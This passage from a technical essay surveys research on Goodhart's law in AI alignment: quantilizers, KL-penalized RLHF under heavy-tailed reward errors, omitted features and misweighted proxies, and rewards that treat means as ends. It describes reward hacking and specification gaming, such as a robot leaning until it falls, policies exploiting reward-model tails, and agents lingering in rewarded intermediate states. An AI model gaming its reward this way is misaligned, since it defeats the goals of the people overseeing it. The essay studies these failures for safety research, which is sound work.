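*Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023) measured which functions small networks tend to compute. Each network answered yes or no to 128 possible inputs. When the researchers set the parameters at random 100 million times, simple functions came up far more often than complex ones. They then trained networks on 64 of the inputs and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit the training inputs perfectly, and a learner that chose among them at random did no better than chance on the test inputs.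 The trained networks did much better than this when the correct function was simple. When one type of network was given more widely spread starting weights, its bias toward simple functions weakened and it made more mistakes on simple targets.

A real network's preference is therefore a measurable property of its design and starting weights, and nobody has to pick it by hand. However, Mingard and colleagues measured typical-case error, the share of wrong answers on unseen inputs. The likelihood of catastrophe depends on the single input that V ranks highest, and a preference for simple functions might or might not keep that input safe.

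Networks can learn spikes. In *Mind the spikes* (2023), networks fit noisy training data exactly by combining a smooth function with very thin spikes at the noisy points, and they still predicted new data well. These networks needed specially designed activation functions, the simple operations that each unit applies to its input, so the result doesn't show that ordinary training produces spikes. But it does suggest a more natural way for spikes to arise than the one in the proof. If a human rater mistakenly marked a terrible situation as perfect, a network of this kind could learn a spike at that situation, with hardly any effect on its average error.

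## Theory: error on the situations an optimizer selects

A spike in V does harm only if the optimizer is likely to select a situation where it occurs. A network with such a spike will pass ordinary tests, and it may do no damage as long as the optimizer's choices stay near ordinary ones. The exact measure of "near" here is the largest factor by which the optimizer raises the probability of any situation.

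### From typical-case error to error under optimization

Call this factor r, so that O(x) ≤ r · D(x) for every situation x. Each term in the sum for error under optimization is then at most r times the matching term for typical-case error, and so

error under optimization ≤ r · typical-case error

None of this depends on how steep V is, how many dimensions the world has or where the mistakes lie. Gleave and colleagues' bound contains K for the same reason. If V passes Cross and colleagues' continuous test with tolerance α and error rate β, its average gap under O is at most α + r·β, because selection can't enlarge an error that is already within the tolerance. Their thin spike had a typical-case error of about 0.0003. An optimizer with an r of 100 would therefore have an average gap of at most 0.03, and would need an r of more than 3,000 to put all its probability on the spike.

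The same product limits how much true value the optimizer gives up. Consider two of the distributions that stay within a factor r of D, the one with the highest average V and the one with the highest average U. Both give any situation x a probability between 0 and r · D(x), so their probabilities for x differ by at most r · D(x). Much the same algebra as for the 2ε bound then shows that the V-optimizer's average true value is lower than the U-optimizer's by at most r times the typical-case error.

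One way to keep r small is to draw n options from D and pick the one with the highest V. An option can be picked only if it is among the n draws, and the probability of that is at most n times its probability under D, so r is at most n. With a hundred draws from the million plans, this method picks the worthless plan about one time in ten thousand, and the average true value of the plan it picks is 0.89.

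A quantilizer that picks from the top fraction q of options, ranked by V, multiplies the probability of each of them by 1/q, so r = 1/q. For the million plans the arithmetic gives these figures:

| Picks from the top | r | Chance of the worthless plan (= error under optimization) | Average true value | Value lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 0.001% | 0.855 | 0.045 |
| 1% | 100 | 0.01% | 0.895 | 0.005 |
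| 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.001 |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 1% | 0.891 | 0.009 |
| 0.001% | 100,000 | 10% | 0.810 | 0.090 |
| one plan | 1,000,000 | 100% | 0 | 0.900 |

In this example the error equals the bound, because the one mistake is always at the top of the ranking. The quantilizer that picks from the top 1% has an expected error of one in ten thousand and loses almost nothing.

The bound also makes typical-case testing useful again. If 10,000 random checks turn up no mistake, a tester can be 95% sure that V is wrong about fewer than 3 situations in 10,000. Since no gap exceeds 1, a quantilizer that picks from the top 1% then has an error of at most 0.03. With 30,000 clean checks, this limit falls to 0.01. The number of checks needed grows with r but not with the number of dimensions, whereas limiting the largest gap takes more checks as dimensions are added. To limit the error to 0.01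 for an optimizer that picks from the top millionth, the tester needs 300 million clean checks.

### What a quantilizer needs

Jessica Taylor proposed quantilizers while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In her version, D might be a set of actions weighted by how likely a human is to take them. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced her work, describes an AI that has to reduce cancer rates and finds it can do so by increasing another fatal illness. A person would almost never do this, so a quantilizer built on human actions would rarely do it either, even if V scores it highly. Taylor's version of the bound concerns costs that V leaves out. Picking from the top 10% makes the expected cost at most 10 times what it would be if actions were drawn from all of D, and picking from the top 1% makes it at most 100 times. She also shows that quantilizers are the best strategy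 among those with this guarantee.

The guarantee is relative to D, so D has to be safe by a wide margin. If one in a thousand actions in D has a disastrous effect that V overlooks, the rate of disastrous actions in the top 1% may be no higher than in D, or it may be as high as one in ten.

It also matters whether a tester lets underestimates cancel overestimates when averaging the errors. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, allows this by assuming only that V doesn't overrate ordinary actions on average, which is a weaker assumption than a small typical-case error. Suppose V underrates nine actions in ten by 0.1 and overrates the tenth by 0.9. Its average error is zero, but a quantilizer that picks from the top 10% may pick only overrated actions. Carey proves that under his assumption the quantilizer has a useful guarantee only if V's underestimates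 are limited, and the limit has to be tight when q is small. If V can underrate actions by any amount, the only safe policy is to imitate D. Typical-case error avoids this problem because it ignores the sign of each gap, so in the example it is 0.18. Taylor's warning about worlds in which ordinary actions are often very good or very bad concerns the same cancellation. The good and bad effects may balance when people act normally, but a quantilizer keeps the bad ones and loses the good ones.

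Carey also compared quantilizers with imitators and maximizers in three simulated tasks: a car that has to climb a hill, a hopping robot and a pinball game. He gave each task a faulty score. The robot, for example, earned points for leaning forward, and the maximizer made it lean until it fell over. By the true score, the quantilizers did better than the maximizers in all three tasks. They clearly beat imitation only in the hopping task, at q = 0.01, and did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. Only the pinball task met the conditions of the theorem. These small experiments used trained approximations of quantilizers, so they don't test the bound itself, but they show that a quantilizer can be safe without being very useful.

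Repeated choices weaken the guarantee much more. In the railway example with twenty switches, suppose that all 1,048,576 settings are equally likely under D. Turning any one switch is slightly useful, but turning all twenty causes a crash, which V does not measure. A quantilizer that picks a whole setting from the top half at most doubles the chance of a crash, to about one in 500,000. One that takes the switches one at a time, each time picking from the better half of its two options, turns every switch and always causes a crash. Each choice is only twice as likely as under D, but over twenty choices the factors multiply to 2²⁰, or 1,048,576.

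If the harm from each choice were separate and added up, the total would still be at most twice that under D. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* makes an independence assumption of this kind, which the twenty switches violate because the harm lies entirely in the combination. The paper extends quantilization to environments in which an agent acts over many steps, and shows that finding the best policy is not fundamentally harder than in ordinary optimization.

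The bound also limits what a quantilizer can achieve. If ordinary people would find a cure once in a billion attempts, a quantilizer that picks from the top 1% finds it at most once in ten million. A developer who wants results that ordinary behaviour almost never produces needs a very large r, and then no feasible amount of testing can make r times the typical-case error small.

### Why nobody can sample O beforehand

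Measuring the error under optimization directly, without the bound, requires drawing situations from O, which doesn't exist until the optimizer runs. Under Cross and colleagues' definition, two optimizers with the same V, starting distribution and power can still produce different distributions, because one spreads its probability over many high-scoring situations while the other concentrates it on one.

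Repairing V also changes O. Suppose V overrates ten of the million plans. A tester runs a maximizer in a simulation, sees which bad plan it picks and corrects that plan's score. The maximizer then picks the next bad plan, so the tester finds the mistakes one at a time. A test that finds no mistake applies only to the V and the optimizer tested. Reweighting samples from D to resemble O doesn't help much either, because the samples must first include the rare situations, which takes about r draws when r is large.

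A deployed system can also change the world that its designers tested it in. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, simulate a program that recommends items to a user whose declared taste drifts toward what they have already seen. The measure for choosing among candidate programs underestimates this drift but is otherwise right. Over 100,000 random candidates, the measure had a correlation of 0.8 with the user's real satisfaction. The best candidate scored 56,539 on real satisfaction, while the candidate that the measure ranked highest scored 986. El-Mhamdi and Hoang don't regard so simple a model as compelling evidence, but it shows why a test on fixed data can miss the problem, since the data come from users whom the program has not yet influenced. If the program brings about situations that have zero probability under D, neither r nor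 K has a finite value.

### Selection favours overestimates

Even if V has no overall tendency to overestimate or underestimate, it will usually overestimate the option it ranks highest. This is known as the optimizer's curse, which *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) takes from Smith and Winkler's work on decision analysis. Suppose ten options are all worth exactly 0.5, and V estimates each with an independent bell-shaped error whose standard deviation is 0.1. The average gap between an option's estimate and its true worth is about 0.08. But the highest of the ten estimates averages 0.65, so the gap at the chosen option is about 0.15. With a thousand options, it is about 0.32.

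In this example the chooser is disappointed but loses no value, because all the options are equally good. A chooser can also lose value when the error under optimization is zero. Suppose V is right about every plan except the best one, to which it wrongly gives 0. A maximizer then takes the second-best plan, about which V is exactly right, so the error under optimization is zero however much better the best plan would have been. O covers only the chosen option, but the loss also depends on how far V underrates the best one, as in the two-option derivation.

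How much of a high score is real depends on the distribution of the errors. Suppose V = U + X, where X is the error, and U and V can take any value instead of being limited to the range from 0 to 1. Suppose also that U and X are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and equal variance. If an option has a V of 6, U and X each contribute 3 on average, because they have the same distribution. On average, then, half of any gain in V is real. If the variances differ, the real share is the variance of U divided by the sum of the two variances.

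With a million options drawn this way, the highest V is about 6.9 on average, in units of U's standard deviation. The true value of that option is about 3.4, compared with 4.9 for the best one available. The maximizer falls well short of the best option but still does far better than a random pick, and the true value of its choice keeps rising as the number of options grows. This is regressional Goodhart, as when a basketball team drafts players on height.

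The half-and-half split comes from the bell curve, which makes one huge deviation much less likely than two moderate ones. A score of 10 is about 70 billion times as likely to come from a true value of 5 and an error of 5 as from a true value of 0 and an error of 10. If large errors instead follow a power law, with a density that falls off as 1/x⁴, the second combination is about 17,000 times as likely as the first. An extremely high score then almost always means an extreme error on an ordinary option.

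### Heavy tails and limits on divergence

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, ask what this means for the way developers train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a reward model on people's judgments of a model's outputs, then train the language model to score highly on it. To stop the model from drifting into territory where the reward model is unreliable, they subtract a penalty for moving away from the base model, the one they started from. In the notation used here the reward model is V, the base model's outputs follow D and the trained model's outputs follow O. The penalty is proportional to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

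KL divergence = Σₓ O(x) · ln(O(x) / D(x))

KL divergence is the average logarithm of the same ratio that r caps, so a limit on it still allows a few situations to become far more likely. A quantilizer that picks from the top 1% has a KL divergence of ln 100, or about 4.6. An optimizer that maximizes average V over the million plans, subject only to a KL divergence limit of 4.6, chooses the worthless plan about 17% of the time, compared with 0.01% for the quantilizer.

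When errors are heavy-tailed, the gap has no upper limit. A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than every exponential function of x as x grows. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the base model's scores have a heavy tail, there are policies with an arbitrarily high average score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base model. Such a policy behaves almost exactly like the base model but draws a tiny fraction of its outputs from far out in the tail.

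Suppose the chance of a score above t is 1/t³. Raising the chance of a score above 1,000 from one in a billion to one in a hundred adds about 15 to the average score, at a KL divergence of 0.15 from the original distribution. Raising the chance of a score above a million to one in a hundred thousand also adds about 15, at a divergence of 0.0003. If scores instead followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, raising the chance of a score above 1,000 to one in a hundred would take a divergence of about 5,000.

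Kwa and colleagues also prove that if true value has a light tail (one that isn't heavy), the average true value of a policy with a small enough KL divergence can't differ much from the base model's. So when the heavy tail comes from errors in the reward model, a policy can reach any score while its outputs are on average no better than the base model's. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, although "catastrophic" is milder here than in Cross and colleagues' definition, because true value falls back to where it started, not to its lowest possible level.

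This holds even if the errors depend on true value. But the theorem shows only that such policies exist, and Kwa and colleagues think that ordinary training with a penalty would more likely let the score and the divergence grow together. They expect more trouble when developers hold the divergence at a fixed target. A model can then raise its average score with the least added divergence by making its rare cheating outputs more extreme, and it frees up divergence for this by letting the quality of its other outputs fall. Laidlaw and colleagues have proposed penalizing divergence in the states an agent visits instead of the actions it takes, but this would not fix the weakness of KL divergence.

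The paper's favorable result does require U and X to be independent. Under the penalty, the best policy multiplies the base probability of each output by e^(V/β), where β is now the strength of the penalty, and rescales. Since V = U + X, this factor is e^(U/β) times e^(X/β), so if U and X are independent, the policy raises true value as much as it would without any error. Kwa and colleagues conclude that if both also have light tails and U has no upper limit, average true value grows without limit as the penalty weakens.

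The theorem as stated is slightly too broad. Suppose U and X follow exponential distributions with means 1 and 2, both of which are light-tailed. As β falls toward 2, the average error grows without limit while the average true value approaches only 2, and below that point no best policy exists. The conclusion holds for errors whose tails are thinner than those of any exponential distribution, such as normally distributed errors.

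Kwa and colleagues obtain a similar pair of results for an optimizer that picks at random among outputs scoring above a threshold, which amounts to a quantilizer whose q shrinks as the threshold rises. If the error is independent of U and its tail is heavy, and sufficiently heavier than U's, the average true value returns to that of a random output as the threshold rises. If the error is independent of U and its tail is thinner than every exponential, the average true value grows without limit. A quantilizer's safety under heavy-tailed error therefore depends on someone stopping at a moderate q.

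Kwa and colleagues then checked two open reward models for heavy tails, a small one based on Pythia 1.4B and the medium-sized Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 strings of 1,024 random tokens (the units of text that language models handle) and 16,000 texts of up to 133 tokens that the language model Llama 7B-chat generated. The scores of the generated texts followed a roughly bell-shaped distribution, as did the small model's scores of random strings. Starling's scores of random strings were ambiguous, with one outlier that could indicate a heavy tail.

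Since random sampling seldom reaches the extreme tail, they also searched for high-scoring strings with a method designed for attacking language models. The best string scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for Llama's outputs, but Llama would almost never write it. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 and gain only about 0.02 in average score. Keeping only Llama's higher-scoring outputs would raise the average far more for the same divergence.

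This is decent but not conclusive evidence against heavy tails in those two models. The search covered a tiny part of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible strings, and it measured V rather than the error. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors but don't prove them, because heavy tails in U and X could in principle cancel. No function on a finite set of strings strictly has a heavy tail, so the practical question is whether large scores follow a heavy-tailed pattern over the range an optimizer can reach. Clipping V to a fixed range would rule out unlimited scores, but it would introduce errors where true value varies enormously. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent whose reward would no longer reflect the size of its largest gains and losses.

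### When optimization helps, stalls or harms

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, sort the possible outcomes by what happens to average true value as selection on V becomes stricter without limit. In the best case U reaches its maximum and V stays informative to the end. In the benign case U also reaches its maximum, although the correlation between V and U among the top-scoring options shrinks to zero. In the weak case U stalls somewhere below its maximum, and in the strong case it falls to its minimum. Several worked cases show which assumptions lead where:

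| True value U | Error X | Average U as selection on V tightens | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| bell-shaped | bell-shaped, independent | rises without limit | Majka and El-Mhamdi |
| even between 0 and 1 | exponential, independent | rises, then stays level | El-Mhamdi and Hoang |
| even between 0 and 1 | power law, independent | rises, then falls back to the average of a random pick | El-Mhamdi and Hoang |
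| bell-shaped | bell-shaped for middling U, otherwise zero | stalls | Kwa and colleagues |
| exponential | power law, largest when U is low | falls to the minimum | Majka and El-Mhamdi |
| no lower limit | power law, heaviest tail when U is worst | falls without limit | El-Mhamdi and Hoang |

When U and X are independent and both follow power laws, the one with the heavier tail dominates. If that is U, V becomes an almost perfect guide to U among the top-scoring options. If X has a much heavier tail, the correlation between U and V there turns negative. In one example from El-Mhamdi and Hoang, average true value rose steadily, and the correlation turned negative only when selection reached about one option in four million.

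They also work out how selective it is safe to be, given the overall correlation between V and U. With a power-law error and a U spread evenly between 0 and 1, selection starts to backfire at roughly the top 49% for a correlation of 0.9, and the top 14% for a correlation of 0.99. Picking safely from the top 1% would require a correlation of about 0.99995. These figures are rules of thumb from an approximation that works best when the errors are small. With bell-shaped errors and a correlation of 0.99, V stays a good guide down to about the top one in 50 billion. Ordinary testing measures the correlation under D, so testers can learn little from it about how far it is safe to optimize unless they also know the shape of the errors.

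### Without independence

The lower rows of the table drop the assumption that errors are independent of true value, and the results get worse. Majka and El-Mhamdi find one reassuring case, in which U and X are jointly bell-shaped, so that any dependence between them follows a straight line. If a is the variance of U, b the variance of X and c their covariance, then among options with V above a high threshold m, the average U is about

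(a + c) / (a + b + 2c) · m

With equal variances and no covariance, this gives one half, as before. Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that U varies more than X, which makes the fraction positive, so true value always rises with V. Without that condition the fraction can be negative. With a = 1, b = 9 and c = −2, it is −1/6, and optimizing V lowers true value. But V and U would then be negatively correlated in ordinary situations too, and a tester would notice immediately. When the variables are jointly normal, the relation that holds under D continues at the extremes.

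Majka and El-Mhamdi conclude more broadly that dependence doesn't change the outcome when U and X both have light tails. A counterexample from Kwa and colleagues shows that this holds only for the jointly bell-shaped case. In it, U is bell-shaped with a variance of 1. X is bell-shaped with mean zero and a variance of 4 when U lies between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. Both have light tails, and V is right on average at every level of U. But the highest scores go to middling options with large positive errors, because the scores of those options vary the most. The average true value of the selected options levels off, although much better options exist. (Kwa and colleagues give its limit as 0, but it is 1, because middling options with U near 1 need slightly smaller errors to score as high.) An unbiased, light-tailed error is therefore not enough to make optimization safe.

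Dependence between error and true value can also make true value fall rather than just stop rising. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's second case, errors have a power-law tail and tend to be larger where true value is lower. The least valuable options then get the highest V, and average true value falls to zero, its minimum. A lighter tail makes the fall faster, because under this kind of dependence a given large error then implies an even lower U. The independent case would lead one to expect the reverse. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's worst case is harder to detect. The error has mean zero and the same variance at every level of U, and only the thickness of its tail varies, so comparing averages and spreads across good and bad situations would not reveal the problem. Average true value still falls without limit. Both cases were built to be bad, and neither shows that learned values behave this way.

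The guarantee from r doesn't require independence, because it limits how far the optimizer can go and assumes nothing about the errors. Kwa and colleagues' proof that high-scoring but useless policies exist under heavy tails doesn't require it either. The results in which an optimizer can increase V without limit and still do well do require independence or an equally strong assumption, such as a joint normal distribution.

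Kwa and colleagues think real reward models probably violate independence, though their evidence is indirect. The reward models they measured seem to have light tails. If the errors were also independent, more optimization would keep helping, yet experimenters have seen true quality fall when they optimized hard against a reward model. One explanation they offer is that outputs with large errors tend to have features that people dislike. Yudkowsky's mind without boredom is an extreme case of dependent errors, because V is most wrong about the endless replay, which is nearly worthless. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* derives harm from a proxy without a theory of errors, using only the fact that resources are limited and an optimizer diverts them from whatever V leaves out.

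## Theory: missing features and wrong weights

The results so far describe the size, frequency or tails of V's errors, whatever their cause. In Yudkowsky's examples, such as the mind without boredom, V is wrong because it leaves out something that makes a situation good. To study this kind of error, researchers break value into features, aspects of the world that each contribute to U, and ask what an optimizer does to the features that V leaves out.

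### A feature that V leaves out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) describe a state of the world as a list of numbers, one per feature. More of any feature is better, and each has a lowest possible value. Raising any feature raises the state's cost, and a state is feasible only if its cost stays within a budget. U depends on all the features, but V leaves some out because the designers could not list or measure them. An optimizer moves the world through feasible states towards the highest V.

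If the world settles into a final state, every feature that V omits is at its minimum there. Suppose novelty, which V omits, were still above its minimum. Lowering it slightly would leave V unchanged and free part of the budget. The optimizer could use that part on a feature V does include and raise V, so the original state can't have had the highest V. The same argument applies to every other omitted feature.

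Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a platform that recommends content. Its designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and U is the sum of the four. Users' limited attention keeps the sum of the squares of the four at or below 100. V contains only ad revenue and engagement quality. Suppose that no feature can fall below zero, and that the platform starts with 1 for each feature in V and 7 for each of the others, so true value is 16. As the optimizer shifts attention evenly from the omitted pair to the tracked pair, true value rises to its maximum of 20, when all four features equal 5. But V is still rising, so the optimizer continues until each tracked feature is about 7.1 and diversity and well-being are zero. True value is then about 14.1, less than at the start.

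The proof assumes that lowering an omitted feature always frees something the optimizer can use elsewhere. The model therefore excludes features that are by-products of others, as autonomy might be.

The loss from omitting a feature depends on how the features combine. Suppose there are a hundred features, the sum of their squares is limited as on the platform, and V leaves one out. If true value is the sum of the features, the maximizer achieves 99.5% of the best possible value. If true value is their product, it achieves zero, because it sets the omitted feature to zero. Yudkowsky's claim that losing a single value can leave the future without value fits the product, while the losses he accepts as survivable fit the sum. The theorem applies to both cases, so it can't show which one describes human values better.

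### When the omission makes things worse

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also looked for a general condition under which optimizing an incomplete V makes the world bad, rather than just neglecting a feature. They proposed one that Neth calls Compactness. For any level of true value, the states that reach that level and fit within the budget, ignoring the features' minimums, must form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction must either break the budget or take true value below that level. They prove that Compactness holds exactly when optimizing any incomplete V takes true value below any given level, provided that some omitted feature has a low enough minimum.

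Neth tests this on an example with two features, happiness x and beauty y. True value is x + y, neither feature can be negative, and the budget requires 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. In the best state, x and y are both about 3.32, for a true value of about 6.64. Suppose V includes only x, perhaps because nobody can measure beauty. A maximizer then raises happiness to about 4.25 and lets beauty fall to zero, so true value is also about 4.25.

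Whether this is an improvement depends on the starting point. A world that starts at (2, 2) has a true value of 4 and gains 0.25, while one that starts at (3, 3) has a true value of 6 and loses 1.75. Compactness holds in both cases, so it does not guarantee harm. The floor under beauty protects the first world from a loss. If beauty could fall to −10, a maximizer of x would lower true value to about −5.7.

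Neth's other objection is that Compactness excludes every U with a lower bound. If no world can be worse than some level, then every state within the budget reaches that level, and the set of such states is unbounded because the features' minimums don't restrict it. For example, suppose we pass x + y through an S-shaped curve that keeps it between 0 and 1. The new function ranks all states as before, and a maximizer of x does the same damage, but Compactness now fails, as it does for any U on a scale from 0 to 1. There may well be a limit to how bad things can get, and Neth sees no reason why that should make a proxy safe.

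Neth proposes two replacements. One, Minimal Balance, requires that in every feasible state with the highest possible true value, at least one omitted feature is above its minimum. A maximizer of V drives every omitted feature to its minimum, so it can't reach the best state, but it might still improve on the present, as it does from (2, 2).

Actual Balance is a stronger condition. It requires some omitted feature to be above its minimum today, and every feasible state with that feature at its minimum to be worse than today. Maximizing V must then leave the world worse off than doing nothing. The start at (2, 2) doesn't meet this condition, but the start at (3, 3) does, because no feasible state without beauty is worth more than 4.25. Omitting a feature can also be harmless. If the budget is x + y ≤ 5 and true value is x + 2y, maximizing y gives the same result as maximizing true value, and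 both conditions fail.

These conditions are more plausible than Compactness, partly because they depend only on how U ranks states, not on its scale. But they don't limit the size of the loss. On the S-shaped scale, the start at (3, 3) is worth 0.998 and the state without beauty is worth 0.986, so hardly any value is lost even though Actual Balance holds. The claim that value is fragile also requires that a world without the omitted feature be worth almost nothing. Neth also acknowledges that the results describe where optimization ends, not how soon it becomes harmful.

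Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest ways to avoid the harm. If the optimizer can't change the omitted features, designers can choose a V that matches U in every state the optimizer can reach. They can also keep replacing V, each time including only the features that currently yield the most and the least true value per unit of cost, and holding the others fixed. Under Compactness and some smoothness assumptions, this repeated replacement leads to the best state. Neth replies that designers who could measure all of this would hardly need a proxy. A more modest approach is to stop whenever things get worse, but people may notice too late or be unable to tell what caused the decline.

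### The right features with the wrong weights

A V can also include every feature but weight them wrongly. In Neth's example, a maximizer of 1.1x + 0.9y ends up only 0.015 below the best true value of 6.64. This V never differs from U by more than about 0.42, so the 2ε bound guarantees only that the loss is at most 0.85. The loss grows as the weights become less accurate. If V counts happiness twice as heavily as beauty, the loss is 0.17, and at ten times it is 1.60. At 19 times, the maximizer removes beauty entirely and loses 2.40, the same as if V had left beauty out.

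A small error in the weights can still produce a world that looks very different from the best one but is nearly as good. Suppose that x is happiness, y is beauty, the budget is x + y ≤ 4, true value is 1.01x + 0.99y, and V swaps the two weights. The best state is all happiness, but the maximizer of V chooses all beauty and loses about 2% of the value.

Cross and colleagues ask how bad the result can be if V includes all the right features but can trade them off in any way. Their V can be any continuous function that rises whenever one feature rises and the others stay fixed, so it need not be a weighted sum. The answer depends on the frontier, the set of feasible points at which no feature can increase without another decreasing. They prove that, for a bounded feasible region, some such V drives average true value to η or below, whatever the optimizer, if and only if some point on the frontier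 is worth η or less.

The worst case for a V with the right features is the worst point on the frontier. A maximizer of such a V always ends up on the frontier, because from any other point it could raise one feature without lowering any other. So it can't do worse than the worst frontier point. Cross and colleagues also construct, for any frontier point, a V whose single highest value lies there, so a maximizer can end up at the worst one.

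Their example is an agent that runs a restaurant's kitchen on a fixed budget. The agent has been trained to pursue two features, meals served and customer satisfaction, and has accurate data on both. Better ingredients please customers more but leave money for fewer meals. Plotted against each other, the two features form a curved frontier, and at one end the kitchen serves as many meals as possible and satisfies nobody. Some V that rises with both features is highest at that end. Among plans with equal numbers of meals, this V still ranks the one with happier customers higher, but it ranks the plan with the most meals above all others.

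Suppose both features run from 0 to 1 and the curve is a quarter of a circle. If true value is the sum of the two, it is 1.41 at the best point and 1 at the end of the curve, or 71% of the best. Maximizing a V that weights meals ten times as heavily as satisfaction leads to a point near that end, where satisfaction is 0.1 and true value is 1.09. True value may be closer to the product of the two, since a meal that nobody enjoys is worth little. In that case, it is almost zero at the end of the curve.

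In Neth's example, the frontier runs from (0, 4.25) to (4.25, 0), and its worst points are the two ends. A V with both features but the wrong weights can therefore do as badly as one with happiness alone. The same holds more generally in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model when the feasible region is bounded. A maximizer with an incomplete V uses its whole budget, so it ends at a point on the frontier that some V with all the features would also have led to. It is therefore not enough for an AI's values to include everything people care about.

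A complete catastrophe, in which true value falls to its lowest feasible level, requires a feasible point that has more of some feature and less of another than each other feasible point. Two corners of a slanted rhombus meet this condition. The restaurant has no such point, because the kitchen could serve nothing and please nobody, which is worse than serving many bad meals. Cross and colleagues call regions with such a point "possible, but not terribly natural". They say the same of regions with no danger at all, such as one in which a single state has the most of every feature.

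The theorem doesn't establish how likely such a V is, but the arithmetic suggests that a serious loss in Neth's example requires a serious mistake about the weights. In a bounded region, a V whose weights are all nearly right has a small uniform error, so the 2ε bound applies.

### A means treated as an end

V can also go wrong by rewarding something people want only as a means to something else. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) begins with Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. In the second case, an assistant that assumes she likes the taste will keep serving vegetables when it should be looking for healthier ice cream.

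Their main example has three states. The common state gives no reward, and an agent that tries to leave it succeeds with a small probability ε at each step, moving to the instrumental state. There the agent gets a reward of −1 per step and can either stay or move on to the terminal state, which gives a large reward M and sends the agent back to the common state. The agent tries to maximize its average reward per step.

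Let M be 1,000 and ε be 1/100. A round trip takes 102 steps on average and earns 999, or about 9.8 per step. Suppose the learned reward is right about the common and terminal states but gives M/20, or 50, for the instrumental state instead of −1. Under the learned reward, round trips earn 10.3 per step and staying in the instrumental state earns 50. A maximizer therefore stays there forever, and its true average reward is −1 per step, the lowest any behaviour can achieve.

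Whether a reward of 50 instead of −1 is a slight error depends on what the error is compared with. Rewards for single steps run from −1 to 1,000, so the error of 51 is about 5% of that range, and no state has a larger one. But long-run averages can vary only between −1 and 9.8, and an agent that stays put incurs the error at every step, so its average is off by nearly five times that range. The 2ε bound doesn't help here for the same reason that it doesn't help when an AI can reach only a narrow band of futures.

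Marklund and colleagues prove a more general result about this example. They call a learned reward conflated to degree β if, apart from stretching and shifting, it is a mixture of the true reward, with weight 1 − β, and each state's long-run prospects, with weight β. For any β above zero, a maximizer of the learned reward gets the worst possible average once M is large enough and ε small enough. When β is 5%, the proof covers every M above 3,600 and every ε below 1/60.

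Here the environment becomes more extreme as the error shrinks, but in any one environment of this kind, a small enough error is harmless. With M at 1,000 and ε at 1/100, the agent would still make round trips if it learned a reward of 9 for the instrumental state. The danger begins when that learned reward reaches about 9.9.

The mistake can arise from a common method of learning rewards from human choices, which assumes that people compare two short stretches of behaviour by the reward each contains. People often prefer the stretch that leaves them better placed for the future instead. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people compare single steps in this way, then even with unlimited data the learned reward equals the long-run prospects of each state, up to a constant. That is conflation to degree 1, and in the example above it produces the worst outcome for any M greater than about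 1.01. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, an agent trained on a learned reward climbed a ladder that leads towards a key and then stayed on the top rung.

The theorem covers only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues concede that their definition of conflation is probably too strict for real systems. They expect trouble wherever states with high rewards are hard to revisit and an agent can linger in unrewarding states that lead to them. For example, they imagine an AI therapist that treats obsessive compulsive disorder partly by having patients resist a compulsion, first for a minute and later for longer. A cured patient leaves and provides no more reward, so the therapist might keep repeating the one-minute exercise.

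One remedy is to learn two functions from people's choices, one for reward and one for prospects, as Van Roy (2025) describes in *Reward Learning*. Marklund and colleagues suspect that separating the two perfectly may be too difficult, and in their example an imperfect separation may not be enough.

### Which of these errors count as close

Even for a single error, the answer can depend on a scale factor that changes none of the optimizer's choices. Suppose that happiness (x) and beauty are always equal in ordinary situations. If V = x, V is half the true value in those situations, so the typical-case error is large. But when a maximizer reaches the state with 4.25 of happiness and no beauty, V and U are both 4.25, so the error under optimization is zero. The maximizer still loses 2.40 because V underrates the better states it passed up. If V = 2x, V is correct in every ordinary situation,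 so testing there reveals no error. The maximizer chooses the same state, but V is now 8.50 while U is still 4.25.

Training tends to produce the second version, because it adjusts V to match ordinary situations. The table assumes such a V and a maximizer.

| Error in V | Small uniform error? | Small typical-case error? | Small error under optimization? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omits a feature on which most value depends | No | Yes, if the feature normally moves with the others | No |
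| Omits a feature that adds a small, separate share | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Has slightly wrong weights | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Has badly wrong weights | No | Yes, if the features normally move together | No |
| Rewards a means as an end | For single steps, but not for long-run averages | Yes, if people normally pass quickly through the means | For single steps, but not for long-run averages |

In the three-state example, an agent making round trips spends one step in 102 in the instrumental state, so the average error is 0.5 per step. A maximizer spends every step there, which makes the state 102 times as likely and raises the average error by the same factor, to 51.

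Closeness can also be measured by counting information, similar to Yudkowsky's example of 950 bytes out of 1,000. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) counts the bits that a proxy conveys about the true reward. In its model, a sufficiently capable agent that maximizes the expected proxy causes catastrophe unless that number is astronomical. But for any number of bits, there is some proxy with which an agent improves on the present state of the world if its capabilities are constrained enough. Similarly, true value in the content platform example rises from 16 to 20 before it falls.

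## How pessimists and critics rely on closeness

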